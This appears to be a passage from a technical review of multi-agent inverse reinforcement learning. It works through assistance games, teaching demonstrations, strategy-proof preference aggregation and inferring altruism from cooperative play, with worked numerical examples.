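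They tested the method on 200 simulated particles, each of which steered towards the average direction of its neighbours. The inferred reward was highest when a particle was aligned with its neighbours, and agents trained on it flocked much as the original particles had. The method also worked on a grid of 10,000 simulated atoms, each of which copied the majority of its 24 nearest neighbours. However, the particles and atoms followed fixed rules, like the traffic signals of Natarajan and colleagues, so there were no true rewards to recover.

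Šošić and colleagues assumed that the swarm's behaviour arose from local interactions, but acknowledged that an observer generally can't rule out a central controller that sees everything. They also showed that limited vision makes the reward harder to determine. A reward that makes a policy optimal for agents who see the whole swarm also makes it optimal for agents who see only their neighbours, but the reverse need not be true. This ambiguity matters less to engineers who only want to reproduce a behaviour, as in *Show me what you want* (2023), which uses IRL to design robot swarms from demonstrations.

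### Choosing the most random policy

A companion paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021), points out that the individual-level method assumes agents never make mistakes, and that the inferred reward may allow several equilibria. Its method therefore gives each agent a bonus for randomness, which makes the equilibrium unique if the bonus is large enough relative to the rewards. In simulations with imperfect demonstrations, it recovered rewards better than earlier methods.

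Other researchers use the *maximum causal entropy* principle. They choose features that might matter to the agents, such as congestion, and measure their averages in the demonstrations. They then select the most random policy that reproduces these averages and keeps the observed mean field steady, to assume as little as possible beyond the data. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) showed how to solve this problem efficiently when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, allowed much more flexible reward functions. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extended both approaches to agents who care about their undiscounted long-run average reward.

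The 2025 and 2026 papers prove that their algorithms converge and that their target policy forms an equilibrium with the observed mean field. But they assume the demonstrations came from a Nash equilibrium, so they can't test whether a crowd is a team. They also treat the mean field and the feature averages as known exactly, though a real observer would have to estimate them.

Anahtarci and colleagues tested their method on simulated drivers who took the main road 85% of the time in light traffic and 20% of the time in heavy traffic. Their method's policy error was 0.10%, compared with 11.60% for a simpler model that added up separate terms for the traffic, the road and the crowd, and so couldn't represent drivers whose preferred road depended on the traffic. The researchers specified the drivers' behaviour but not their reward, so the test shows only that the method can reproduce the behaviour.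 The drivers used both roads at every level of traffic. If they were in an exact Nash equilibrium, as the method assumes, they must always have been indifferent between the roads.

Even a small policy error can matter in a crowd, because the mean field changes if everyone makes the same error. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) therefore proposes the Nash imitation gap, a measure that is zero only if the copied policy is an equilibrium. If 90% of drivers took the first road when c = 1, that road would cost 0.9, and anyone on the second road could save 0.1 by switching.

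The malware test of Alkır and colleagues illustrates a more serious problem. Each agent's device has an infection level between 0 and 0.9. The agent loses 0.1 times its own level, plus its own level times the population's average level, plus 0.4 if it repairs the device. The average level in the demonstrations was always 0.317, so each agent lost 0.1 + 0.317 = 0.417 per unit of its own infection. An agent that lost 0.417 per unit regardless of the others' infection levels would behave identically.

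The recovered policy was close to the true one, with no probability off by more than 0.14. But an observer can't tell from the demonstrations whether the crowd affects agents at all, and this is a game only if it does. If a security campaign cut the average level to 0.1, the cost per unit would fall to 0.2 for agents affected by the crowd and stay at 0.417 for the others, who would then have more reason to repair. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to see the same agents in a different crowd, as with the climber who might want company.

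### Whose reward it is

In these papers, "individual reward" means the reward of a typical member, as opposed to the population's average reward. It doesn't mean the reward of any particular person. All the agents have the same reward function, so the model can explain differences in their behaviour only by their states and by chance.

Suppose that half of the drivers use each road and c = 1, so the first road costs 0.5. The drivers on the second road enjoy its scenery, so it costs them only 0.3, while it would cost the others 1. Every driver strictly prefers the road they are on. An observer who assumed that the drivers were identical and that the second road cost everyone 1 would infer that c was 2 and that every driver was indifferent between the roads. Tracking the same people for months would show each of them keeping to one road, but the observer's model could not attribute this to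 their tastes.

The typical member's reward may also include concern for others. If c = 1 and every driver counted the delay they caused others as their own, they would split evenly without a planner. An observer who assumed selfish drivers would again infer c = 2, because the method recovers only the effective reward. Comparing more and less considerate drivers might help separate their concern for others from their own delay, but a model with identical agents has no such differences. Alkır and colleagues list populations with different kinds of agents among the open problems.

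## Teams in which one member must learn the goal from another

Most of the observers discussed so far were outside the group, but in many teams the person trying to work out the goal is a member. For example, a new kitchen hand learns what the chef wants while chopping vegetables for the chef. The chef knows this and may do some things partly to show what they want. An observer who explains such actions only by their direct results will misread them.

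*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a Markov game between a human and a robot with a joint reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. Both know the prior distribution over θ, and each observes the other's actions. Later papers call this an *assistance game*. The joint reward is the human's own reward, so a robot that learns the team's goal also learns the human's.

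The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning. But the robot can help only if it has some idea of θ, so the human has a reason to care what the robot believes, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also points out.

### Paperclips and staples

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

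If the human were working alone, two paperclips would be worth 2θ, two staples 2(1 − θ), and one of each 1. Making one of each is therefore a best choice only if θ is 0.5. If a robot expected the human to choose this way and saw the human make two of one item, it would make 90 of that item. It would make 50 of each only if the human made one of each.

A human who knows how the robot will respond can do better. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

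| Human makes | Value of human's items | Robot makes | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 to tell the robot to make both items, and the team gains about 4. In general, the total is 51 if the human makes one of each, 92θ if the human makes two paperclips, and 92(1 − θ) if the human makes two staples. Making one of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554).

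An observer who saw the human make one of each, and ignored the teaching, would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5 and the human didn't care which item they got. The robot could make this mistake harmlessly, because mixing is the right response anyway. The mistake would matter if the observer used a machine that could make 100 of one kind or 50 of each. At θ = 0.45, 100 staples are worth 55 and the mixture is worth 50, but the observer would think the two were equally good.

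Teaching changes the human's choice for only 11% of the possible values of θ and raises the average total from 69 to 69.3. The example proves that acting as if alone can be a mistake, but the mistake is usually small here.

What a teammate can infer from an action also depends on convention. Suppose the robot makes staples when the human makes two paperclips, and paperclips when the human makes two staples. A human who strongly prefers staples should then make two paperclips, and making staples is the robot's best response to the humans who do this. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although its average reward is lower than that of the natural convention, much like (Low, Low) in Hi-Lo. An observer who assumed that humans make the item they prefer would get most people's preferences backwards.

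Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the best pair of policies the players could follow if they agreed on them before the human saw θ, but leave open how the players would come to agree. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a game with many rounds. The human's preference can change each round, and the assistant sees the human's action and the resulting reward but not the preference. The paper gives each player a learning rule. Under these rules, the human changes habits rarely, and the assistant adapts quickly enough to keep up.

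Over a long game, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee applies only to people who follow the prescribed rule, which they are not required to do.

### Replacing two planners with one

Planning is usually very hard for teammates who know different things, because each must consider everything the other might have seen. In cooperative IRL, the only private information is θ, which the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single imaginary coordinator can therefore do the planning. The coordinator sees everything both players can see, but not θ. It tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule for what to do under each possible θ.

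The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision process in which part of the state is hidden. The number of hidden states is the number of situations multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. At least one optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current situation and the robot's current belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history.

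If θ can take ten values and the human has three actions, the coordinator must still choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules for the human at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows everything relevant to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor. Its method also allows for humans who make mistakes. In the larger problems that could now be solved, the human still taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends assistance games to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with around ten or fewer reward parameters in earlier work.

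Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that once the human has finished and the robot works alone, the robot should act on the average of θ under its belief. Acting on the most probable value can give a worse result. Suppose the office robot thinks there is a 60% chance that θ is 0.4 and a 40% chance that it is 0.7. If it acted on the most probable value, it would make 90 staples, worth 43.2 on average. The average of θ is 0.52, so it should make 50 of each, worth 50.

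### Demonstrations meant to teach

For tasks with a longer course of action, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing what to demonstrate. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as being near certain landmarks. The human picks the route τ that maximises

reward of τ − η × (distance between τ's features and the target features)²

The target features are the ones a robot that knew the true reward would collect on average. The number η sets how much the human cares about teaching compared with the reward collected during the demonstration.

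In a simulated test of the rule, a human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. One example had two areas of high reward. An expert who acted as if alone went straight to the better one and stayed, so the robot learned where the best place was and little else. A teacher following the rule visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the reward was much more accurate. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot inferred the reward better and behaved better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's.

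The robot in these tests used ordinary IRL and didn't know the human was teaching. It did best when it assumed the human would choose well but imperfectly. If it assumed random movement, it would learn nothing from the route, and if it assumed perfection, many different rewards could explain the same route.

### Is the person teaching?

A robot that models a person as a teacher can learn more from each action, but only if that model is correct. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that must learn whether people may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, the two routes are equally good, so someone who isn't teaching takes each half the time, but a teacher always takes the grass.

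Suppose grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden at first, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person isn't teaching gives a probability of 1/3 that grass is allowed, while a robot that assumes teaching is certain that it isn't. Wrongly assuming no teaching only leaves the robot less certain than it could be, but wrongly assuming teaching makes it rule out something that may well be true.

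Milli and Dragan proved that in every game where the human and robot have the same payoff, the team does at least as well when the robot misses the human's teaching as when it assumes teaching that isn't happening. The proof compares both mistakes with a baseline in which the human isn't teaching and the robot responds as well as possible to such a human. If the human starts teaching and the robot doesn't change its response, the team does at least as well as the baseline, because the human would teach only if it helped. If the robot instead starts assuming that the human teaches when they don't, the team does no better than the baseline, because the robot was already responding as well as it could.

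They then examined data from 60 people who had walked through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or costly. Some people earned points only for their own walk. Others knew that a learner would see their walk and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. The second group often visited several safe colours and walked over safe tiles repeatedly. An observer who ignored the learner might think they enjoyed walking on those tiles.

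The robot that assumed no teaching inferred the reward more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that people teach unevenly, and the teaching model described only 70% of this group better than the ordinary model did. This explains only part of the result, because the robot that assumed teaching still inferred the reward more accurately in simulations that included this mixture of people. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can predict people's actions better than another model and still lead to worse inferences about their rewards.

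### Learning by changing the partner's situation

A learner can also draw information from a partner who makes no effort to teach. Kleine Büning and colleagues study a learner who doesn't know the joint reward and a partner who does. Before each episode, the learner commits to a policy and the partner sees it. The partner then faces a single-agent problem whose rules depend on what the learner will do, so the learner designs the partner's environment by choosing a policy.

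Suppose the partner can try one of two doors, and the learner controls the locks. The room behind the left door is worth 1 to the team and the one behind the right door 3, while finding a door locked is worth 0. If both doors are unlocked, the partner goes right, and the learner can infer only that the right room is better. Suppose instead that the learner always unlocks the left door and unlocks the right one with a known probability. If the partner tries the right door when it is unlocked 40% of the time but not when it is unlocked 30% of the time, the right room must be worth between 2.5 and 3.3 times as much as the left.

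Kleine Büning and colleagues proved a strong version of this for rewards that depend only on the state. If the partner responds optimally and the learner can set any rules for how the partner's actions change the state, the partner's response to one particular policy determines the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. The right policy depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't know, but the learner can use the result to check a guess in one episode.

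Few learners have that much control, so the researchers also give an algorithm for ordinary cases. The learner keeps every reward that fits all the partner's responses so far, picks one, commits to the best policy under it and observes the result. Its average loss falls to zero if every reward that would lead the team to bad decisions also implies a prediction about the partner that the learner could observe to be wrong. A wrong reward that never leads to bad decisions can remain in the set.

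If the partner follows the noisy choice rule, the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward and β together. Planning also becomes harder. The learner can do its part in the best joint plan when its partner is perfect, but with a noisy partner, the best policy to commit to may depend on where the episode starts.

In one experiment, the partner moved a cart around a 7 × 7 maze to collect three rewards, and the learner could unlock two doors at a time. Another experiment used randomly generated problems. The learner did much better when it saw the partner's responses to several of its own policies than when it repeatedly saw the response to the first one. This held even when the partner was noisy and the learner saw only the partner's moves, not its full policy. More data from the same environment also helped, but less. Both players were simulated, and the partner always knew the learner's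 policy, which a human teammate often wouldn't.

### When neither teammate knows the other's goals

In these games at least one player knows the full reward, but strangers working together for the first time may each know only their own goals. Standard multi-agent IRL methods fit this case poorly because they usually assume that teammates know one another's rewards and have already reached an equilibrium.

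What such teammates believe affects what we can infer from their actions. Suppose a medic can wait beside an injured person, which is worth v if a colleague comes to help and nothing otherwise, or search elsewhere, which is worth 1. If the medic does each half the time, the two options must be equally good on average. Then v is 2 if the medic thinks the colleague has a 50% chance of coming, but 10 if the medic thinks the chance is 10%.

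Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, first estimate what each team member believed about the other's reward function at every step. They start with a short list of *profiles*, reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. After each of the teammate's actions, they use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each profile according to how well it predicted that action.

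The second stage infers each member's reward separately. For a candidate reward, it simulates that member responding to a teammate who acts according to the beliefs from the first stage. It then adjusts the reward until the simulated member's features, such as searches and rescues, match the real member's.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated agents in a search-and-rescue task. The Medic could treat victims and call for help. The Explorer could search and come when called. Both had to be present to evacuate a victim. In the first set of records, the agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers varied what the method assumed about the agents' beliefs. The table shows the Explorer's inferred weights, and the last column gives the difference in features collected. When the researchers simulated the true reward again, chance alone produced a difference of 2.25.

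| Assumption about the Explorer's view of the Medic | Reaching a teammate who calls | Searching | Evacuating | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Knew the Medic's reward | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 3.06 |
| Inferred it from profiles including the true one | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.13 |
| Inferred it from profiles without the true one | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.26 |

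All three sets of inferred weights reproduced the Explorer's behaviour well, but the Explorer's weight for answering a call was 0.01 under the correct assumption and 0.62 under another. Wu and colleagues describe the weights as very close across these conditions, but this is true only of the Medic. Even for the Medic, the method gave waiting a weight of 0.23 to 0.27, when the true weight was 0.03. The Medic often had to wait for the Explorer before an evacuation, so it was hard to distinguish a preference for waiting from a wish to evacuate victims.

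When the method assumed that each agent was sure the other had the opposite of its true goals, the inferred weights never converged. In a final test, the agents who produced the records actually had to infer each other's goals as they worked, and the method again reproduced their behaviour closely. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested it on people, whose rewards they couldn't check.

The method accounts for agents learning from their teammates but not for agents teaching them. The second stage keeps the beliefs from the first stage fixed, so a simulated agent can't gain anything by changing what its teammate believes. If a Medic walked towards a victim mainly to show the Explorer where to go, the method could only treat this as something the Medic wanted for itself.

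### Joining a team of strangers

In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider AI agents that join an existing team and can't see its reward. Inferring the reward from scratch while working would be slow, so the agents do most of their learning beforehand. They practise with many simulated teams, each with a different, randomly chosen reward, and learn a policy that takes the team's reward as an input.

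When the agents meet a new team, they compare its behaviour with that of the practice teams. The more closely a practice team's actions resemble the new team's, the more probable it becomes that the two teams have the same reward. The agents then use an average of the probable rewards as input to the policy they learned earlier. As with the office robot, using only the most probable reward would not guarantee good decisions.

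The researchers tested this in the combat game StarCraft, using teams that cared to different degrees about surviving and about damaging the enemy. On one map, they paired their agents with 11 kinds of unknown teammate. The agents earned an average reward of 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best alternative, which always fought aggressively. The agents ranked first with 9 of the 11 kinds of teammate. In a hunting game, the teammates changed their goals every 20 rounds, and the agents adapted within 5 to 10 rounds without further training.

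Zhang and colleagues also argue that their inferred rewards converge to the true one, which would make the agents' policies optimal. But their mathematical result guarantees only that the inferred rewards will predict the unknown team's behaviour correctly, which several different rewards can do. The agents are also likely to struggle with a team whose reward is unlike any they practised with.

### Several people and one assistant

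An assistant that serves one person shares that person's goal, so the person has no reason to mislead it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that this changes when an assistant serves several people. The assistant learns each person's reward from a demonstration and then maximises the total reward. Each person still wants the best result for themselves, and can influence the result by changing what they demonstrate.

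Suppose A and B share an office. A prefers 20 °C and B prefers 24 °C, and each person's discomfort is the square of the difference from their preferred temperature. The assistant watches each of them set the thermostat once, then chooses the temperature with the lowest total discomfort, which is the average of the two settings. If both are honest, the room will be at 22 °C. But B can get 24 °C by setting 28 °C, and A can respond by setting a lower temperature. If the thermostat runs from 16 °C to 28 °C, A ends up at 16 °C and B at 28 °C. The room is back at 22 °C, but the assistant is wrong about both preferences and would make the room 4 °C too cold for A on a day when B was away.

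Fickinger and colleagues tested a similar case with an IRL method that pools everyone's demonstrations. A simulated person did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person had similar tastes, but by misleading the robot when their tastes were very different.

A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that no method of inference can remove this problem in general. If demonstrations have little effect on the demonstrators, and people may have any preferences, a rule that always gives the same result for the same demonstrations can be safe from manipulation only if one person decides or only two outcomes are possible. Rules that use chance are not much better.

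The proposed remedy is to learn from demonstrations that matter to the people giving them. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, call this a *collegial* mechanism. Suppose B has to work in the room at whatever temperature B sets. If working at that temperature matters as much to B as the assistant's later choice, and A is honest, B's best whole-degree setting is 25 °C. If it matters twice as much, the best setting is 24 °C. If it matters four times as much to both A and B, each does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

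In general, honesty is best under any rule if the demonstration matters enough compared with the assistant's later actions. The threshold depends on the smallest gap between a person's best option and their next best. If the gap is tiny, a person loses almost nothing by lying, so the demonstration must matter a great deal. If the thermostat in the last case turned smoothly, B would still set it to 24.2 °C. In the researchers' grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when the demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the robot's later route.

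Smaller stakes can still help. In a vote among three people on three options, one voter might value the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for this voter's second and third choices, an honest vote leads to a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second choice gets 0.4. If people must also use the option they vote for, the honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the strategic vote 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that this requirement reduces the share of possible preferences that could lead a voter to vote dishonestly from 1/3 to 1/9.

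Even honest demonstrations may not reveal enough, because they show only what each person likes best. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. One solution is to let each person's choice take effect only the first time they make it. People then have a reason to move on to their second choice, then their third, which gives the assistant a ranking. The assistant still doesn't learn how strong the preferences are, so in the worst case the best possible total could exceed the total it achieves by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

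The same problem arises for chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns a reward from their answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that one strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. They also proved that, with k people, any method that makes honesty everyone's best policy sometimes achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

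Making comparisons takes people little effort, so Kleine Buening and colleagues change how the system combines their preferences. For each feature, it takes the median of the weights it has inferred for different people, treating uncertain estimates cautiously. If a third colleague, C, joined the office and liked 21 °C, the median setting would be 21 °C, and B couldn't raise it by asking for 28 °C. However, the median doesn't minimise total discomfort, which would be 10 at 21 °C but only 8.7 at the average of 21.7 °C.

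Under further assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, and the loss from using the median shrinks as more people take part. But the number of comparisons per person must grow faster than the square of the number of people. The system must also be able to adjust each feature independently, which an office assistant couldn't do if its users cared about both warmth and the heating bill.

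## Separating a cook's own goals from care for or spite towards others

The colleagues who shared a thermostat cared only about their own comfort, but people who work together often care how the others fare too. Someone may put up with a cold room to please a friend or annoy a rival. An assistant that concludes this person likes cold rooms will keep the room colder than they want.

Villin and Dimitrakakis try to separate what a member wants for itself from its care for or spite towards the rest. In their model, the effective reward of member i in a group of n is

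R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + λ_i / (n − 1) × Σ r_k(s, a_k)

where r stands for an individual reward, λ_i for the member's altruism level, and the sum runs over the other members. The idea of an altruism scale goes back to Jack Sawyer, who proposed it in 1966.

In this formula, each member's individual reward depends only on the situation and that member's own action. A cook therefore can't change a colleague's immediate reward, and altruism affects the cook's choices only through the situations that follow. Passing a tomato across the counter helps a colleague because the colleague can then make a soup. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this restriction doesn't limit the model, because the next situation can include any effect of the members' joint action. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, would fit the model if its payoffs arrived one step later.

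The model also assumes that the members know each other's individual rewards, and that each has the same altruism level towards everyone.

### One partner is not enough

Suppose three cooks, A, B and C, work in pairs and care only about whether the kitchen is tidy. A tidy kitchen's total worth to a cook is the cook's own value for it plus the cook's altruism level times the partner's own value. Suppose also that an observer has watched them long enough to know this total for every cook in every pair.

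When C works with B, C acts as if a tidy kitchen were worth 1.5. If B's own value is 1, C may value tidiness at 1.5 and be selfish (an altruism level of 0), value it at 1 and have an altruism level of 0.5, or value it at 2 and have a level of −0.5. Watching more shifts with B wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

C then works with A and acts as if a tidy kitchen were worth 2. Since A doesn't care about tidiness, the 2 must be C's own value. C's altruism level must then be −0.5, so C likes a tidy kitchen but slightly resents B's enjoyment of it. Observing C with a second partner provides the missing equation, as it did for the climber who might have wanted company.

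This inference requires knowing what A and B value, and they may be kind or spiteful too. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore want the observer to see every cook in at least two groups. This requires only one more cook than the number in each group. Three cooks can form three pairs, with each cook in two of them, and four cooks can form three groups of three in which everyone appears at least twice.

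In a larger kitchen, potential shaping adds to the ambiguity. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who watched only one group could recover individual rewards only up to shaping, even if they knew every altruism level. Watching a second group can rule shaping out, because a new partner changes what is likely to happen next.

Their *rank condition* specifies how much the two groups must differ. An observer could make a wrong reward function fit the cook's behaviour by adjusting how much the cook is assumed to expect to gain from each situation onwards. With S situations and two groups, there are 2S of these values. The condition requires that keeping the cook's reward the same in both groups determines all the values, up to a single constant added to every one. It fails if the two partners behave alike, or if the differences in their behaviour don't affect what happens next.

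### Can an error in altruism hide?

The paper's main theorem applies to groups in quantal response equilibrium with a known β. It shows that if every member appears in two groups that satisfy the rank condition, their behaviour determines every altruism level exactly and every individual reward up to a constant.

The proof shows that if the observer has C's altruism level wrong, no other error can hide the mistake. An error in C's expectations about the future can't hide it, because the rank condition lets those expectations shift only by a constant, while a mistake about altruism matters more in some situations than in others. An error in C's own reward can't hide it either, because that reward would need a different correction with each partner. To hide it with an error in the partners' rewards, the observer would have to scale those rewards up or down, and would then mispredict the partners'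 own choices.

The proof rules out these errors only one at a time. As the tidy kitchen example shows, this doesn't establish its conclusion that no combination of them would work. Suppose that A acts as if a tidy kitchen were worth nothing, whoever the partner is, and B acts as if it were always worth 1. Two explanations then fit the behaviour of all three cooks.

| Cook | Acts as if a tidy kitchen were worth | First explanation | Second explanation |
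|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 with B, 0 with C | Own value 0, altruism level 0 | Own value 2, altruism level −2 |
| B | 1 with A, 1 with C | Own value 1, altruism level 0 | Own value 1, altruism level 0 |
| C | 2 with A, 1.5 with B | Own value 2, altruism level −0.5 | Own value 1, altruism level 0.5 |

Both explanations give every cook the same effective reward in every pair, so they predict the same behaviour. No record of the cooks' work, however long, would therefore show whether C is slightly spiteful or slightly kind. The rank condition can still hold, because the cooks behave differently from each other.

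Such coincidences are less likely when people care about more things. If the cooks also wanted orders to go out quickly, and differed in how much, the observer would have six more effective values but only three more unknowns. A rival explanation would have to fit both goals with the same altruism levels.

Another exception occurs in a kitchen of any size when everyone's altruism level is −1. Each member then subtracts the others' average reward from its own, so any pleasure that all of them take equally in the same situation cancels out and cannot be inferred from their behaviour. The theorem is a good guide to large games with varied members, but it needs further conditions to be true in general.

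### Two ways to score an explanation

Villin and Dimitrakakis offer two Bayesian methods for inferring rewards and altruism levels from records of several groups. The first, the *direct reward posterior* (DRP), assumes equilibrium play. It starts with a guess at everyone's individual rewards and altruism levels, computes each group's quantal response equilibrium, and calculates how probable the recorded actions are under that equilibrium, averaging over plausible values of β. The same guess about C has to fit C's shifts with A and with B.

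The second method, the *policy-oriented reward posterior* (PORP), works in two steps. It first estimates each group's policies from the recorded actions alone, without asking why the members act as they do. It then scores each candidate set of rewards by how nearly optimal those policies would be under it. The score is proportional to

prior probability × exp(−c × gap)

where the gap measures how far the policies fall short, and c sets how strictly the observer expects members to be near-optimal.

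The researchers tried two measures of the gap. The first is the most that any member could gain by switching to its best policy while the others kept theirs. The second, the *policy stability gap*, compares each member's policy with the one the noisy choice rule predicts in response to the others' estimated policies. Suppose C tidies up 80% of the time in some situation. If the rule predicts 73% under a candidate reward, the gap in that situation is 0.01. If it predicts 50%, the gap is 0.19. The method adds up each member's gaps over all situations and uses the largest total.

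Computing the policy stability gap requires no search for an equilibrium or a best response. In the main test, PORP took about six minutes using this gap, while Villin and Dimitrakakis report that DRP took an hour and 45 minutes.

PORP, which the paper presents as free of restrictive assumptions about rationality, tolerates departures from equilibrium but still assumes that members come close to following the noisy choice rule. The paper acknowledges that both gaps may fail to capture how people actually go wrong.

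Assuming equilibrium is less restrictive than it sounds unless the form of the noise is also fixed. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that the general version of quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game. DRP can rule out rewards only because it also assumes the exponential rule.

### Random games

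The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 situations and five actions. Four simulated agents played three at a time, which made four possible groups. Each agent had an altruism level drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, and an individual reward of 1 for a random set of actions and 0 for the rest. Every method received 200 records of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split across the four.

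They compared their methods with MAMQL and MA-AIRL, which learn one reward per agent. They adapted both to the altruism model and gave them the true β, but records from only one group. The table shows the squared error in the altruism levels, averaged over ten runs and scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with the policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
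| PORP with the best-policy gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | | 3.313 |

If guessing at random means picking a level uniformly between −5 and 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6, and an error of 0.352 to a miss of about 2.4. Seeing several groups therefore made the best method's estimates of the level much more accurate, and also cut its error in individual rewards by a factor of about seven.

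The difference between errors of 0.024 and 0.855 overstates PORP's advantage over MAMQL, because PORP also had more informative records. With one group each, PORP's error was 0.352 and MAMQL's was 0.855.

DRP's result is harder to reconcile with the claim that one group isn't enough, since its error with one group was only 0.059. In theory, one group leaves many reward functions possible, so something else must have narrowed them down. The simulated agents followed exactly the rule that DRP assumes, and the method used the fact that every individual reward lay between 0 and 1, which excludes many of the alternatives that shaping would allow.

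DRP did less well in a second set of games, with four players drawn from six agents. Its performance fell as the number of records grew, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of fitting equilibria to more data. PORP improved substantially once it had records from five groups. Using more groups involved a trade-off, because each group then supplied fewer records.

In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that both methods performed poorly when the prior over rewards was very tight or very loose. With a nearly flat prior, the methods' estimates of individual rewards were no better than guesses.

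### Three resentful chefs

The second test was a kitchen based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players prepare meals together. Two simulated chefs at a time made tomato soup in a room with 3,420 possible situations. They could help by passing ingredients or get in the way by blocking the pot. Chef 1 got a reward of 1 for delivering a soup, chef 3 for cooking one, and chef 2 for either. All were selfish or mildly antisocial, with altruism levels drawn between −0.25 and 0.

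Each method received 1,000 records, either all from chefs 1 and 2 or split across the three possible pairs. The researchers then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with an AI assistant that acted on the inferred rewards. They set the assistant's altruism towards the remaining chef from −8 to 8, while that chef pursued only its own true reward. They compared this assistant with an ideal one that knew the true rewards. The table shows errors averaged over five runs, including those of a simple method that copies the recorded behaviour.

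| Method | Altruism levels | Individual rewards | Assistant's policy | Chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying behaviour | | | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With records from all three pairs, PORP's assistant came close to the ideal assistant at every altruism level, although the records contained no kind behaviour. Building a kind assistant required information about what each chef wanted, and the method could learn this from the behaviour of resentful chefs.

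The altruism estimates are less accurate than the 0.008 makes them look. If random guesses again range from −5 to 5, 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, slightly more than the whole range of the chefs' true levels. An observer could tell that these chefs were neither very kind nor very cruel, but not that they were spiteful at all.

The last two columns show that an assistant can imitate the ideal assistant well but still help the chef badly. The copying method's policy was closer to the ideal assistant's than MAMQL's was, but the chef did worse with the copying method.

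### When a kind assistant does harm

More worryingly, when the researchers raised the altruism level of MAMQL's assistant, the chef's welfare didn't improve, and in some cases it fell.

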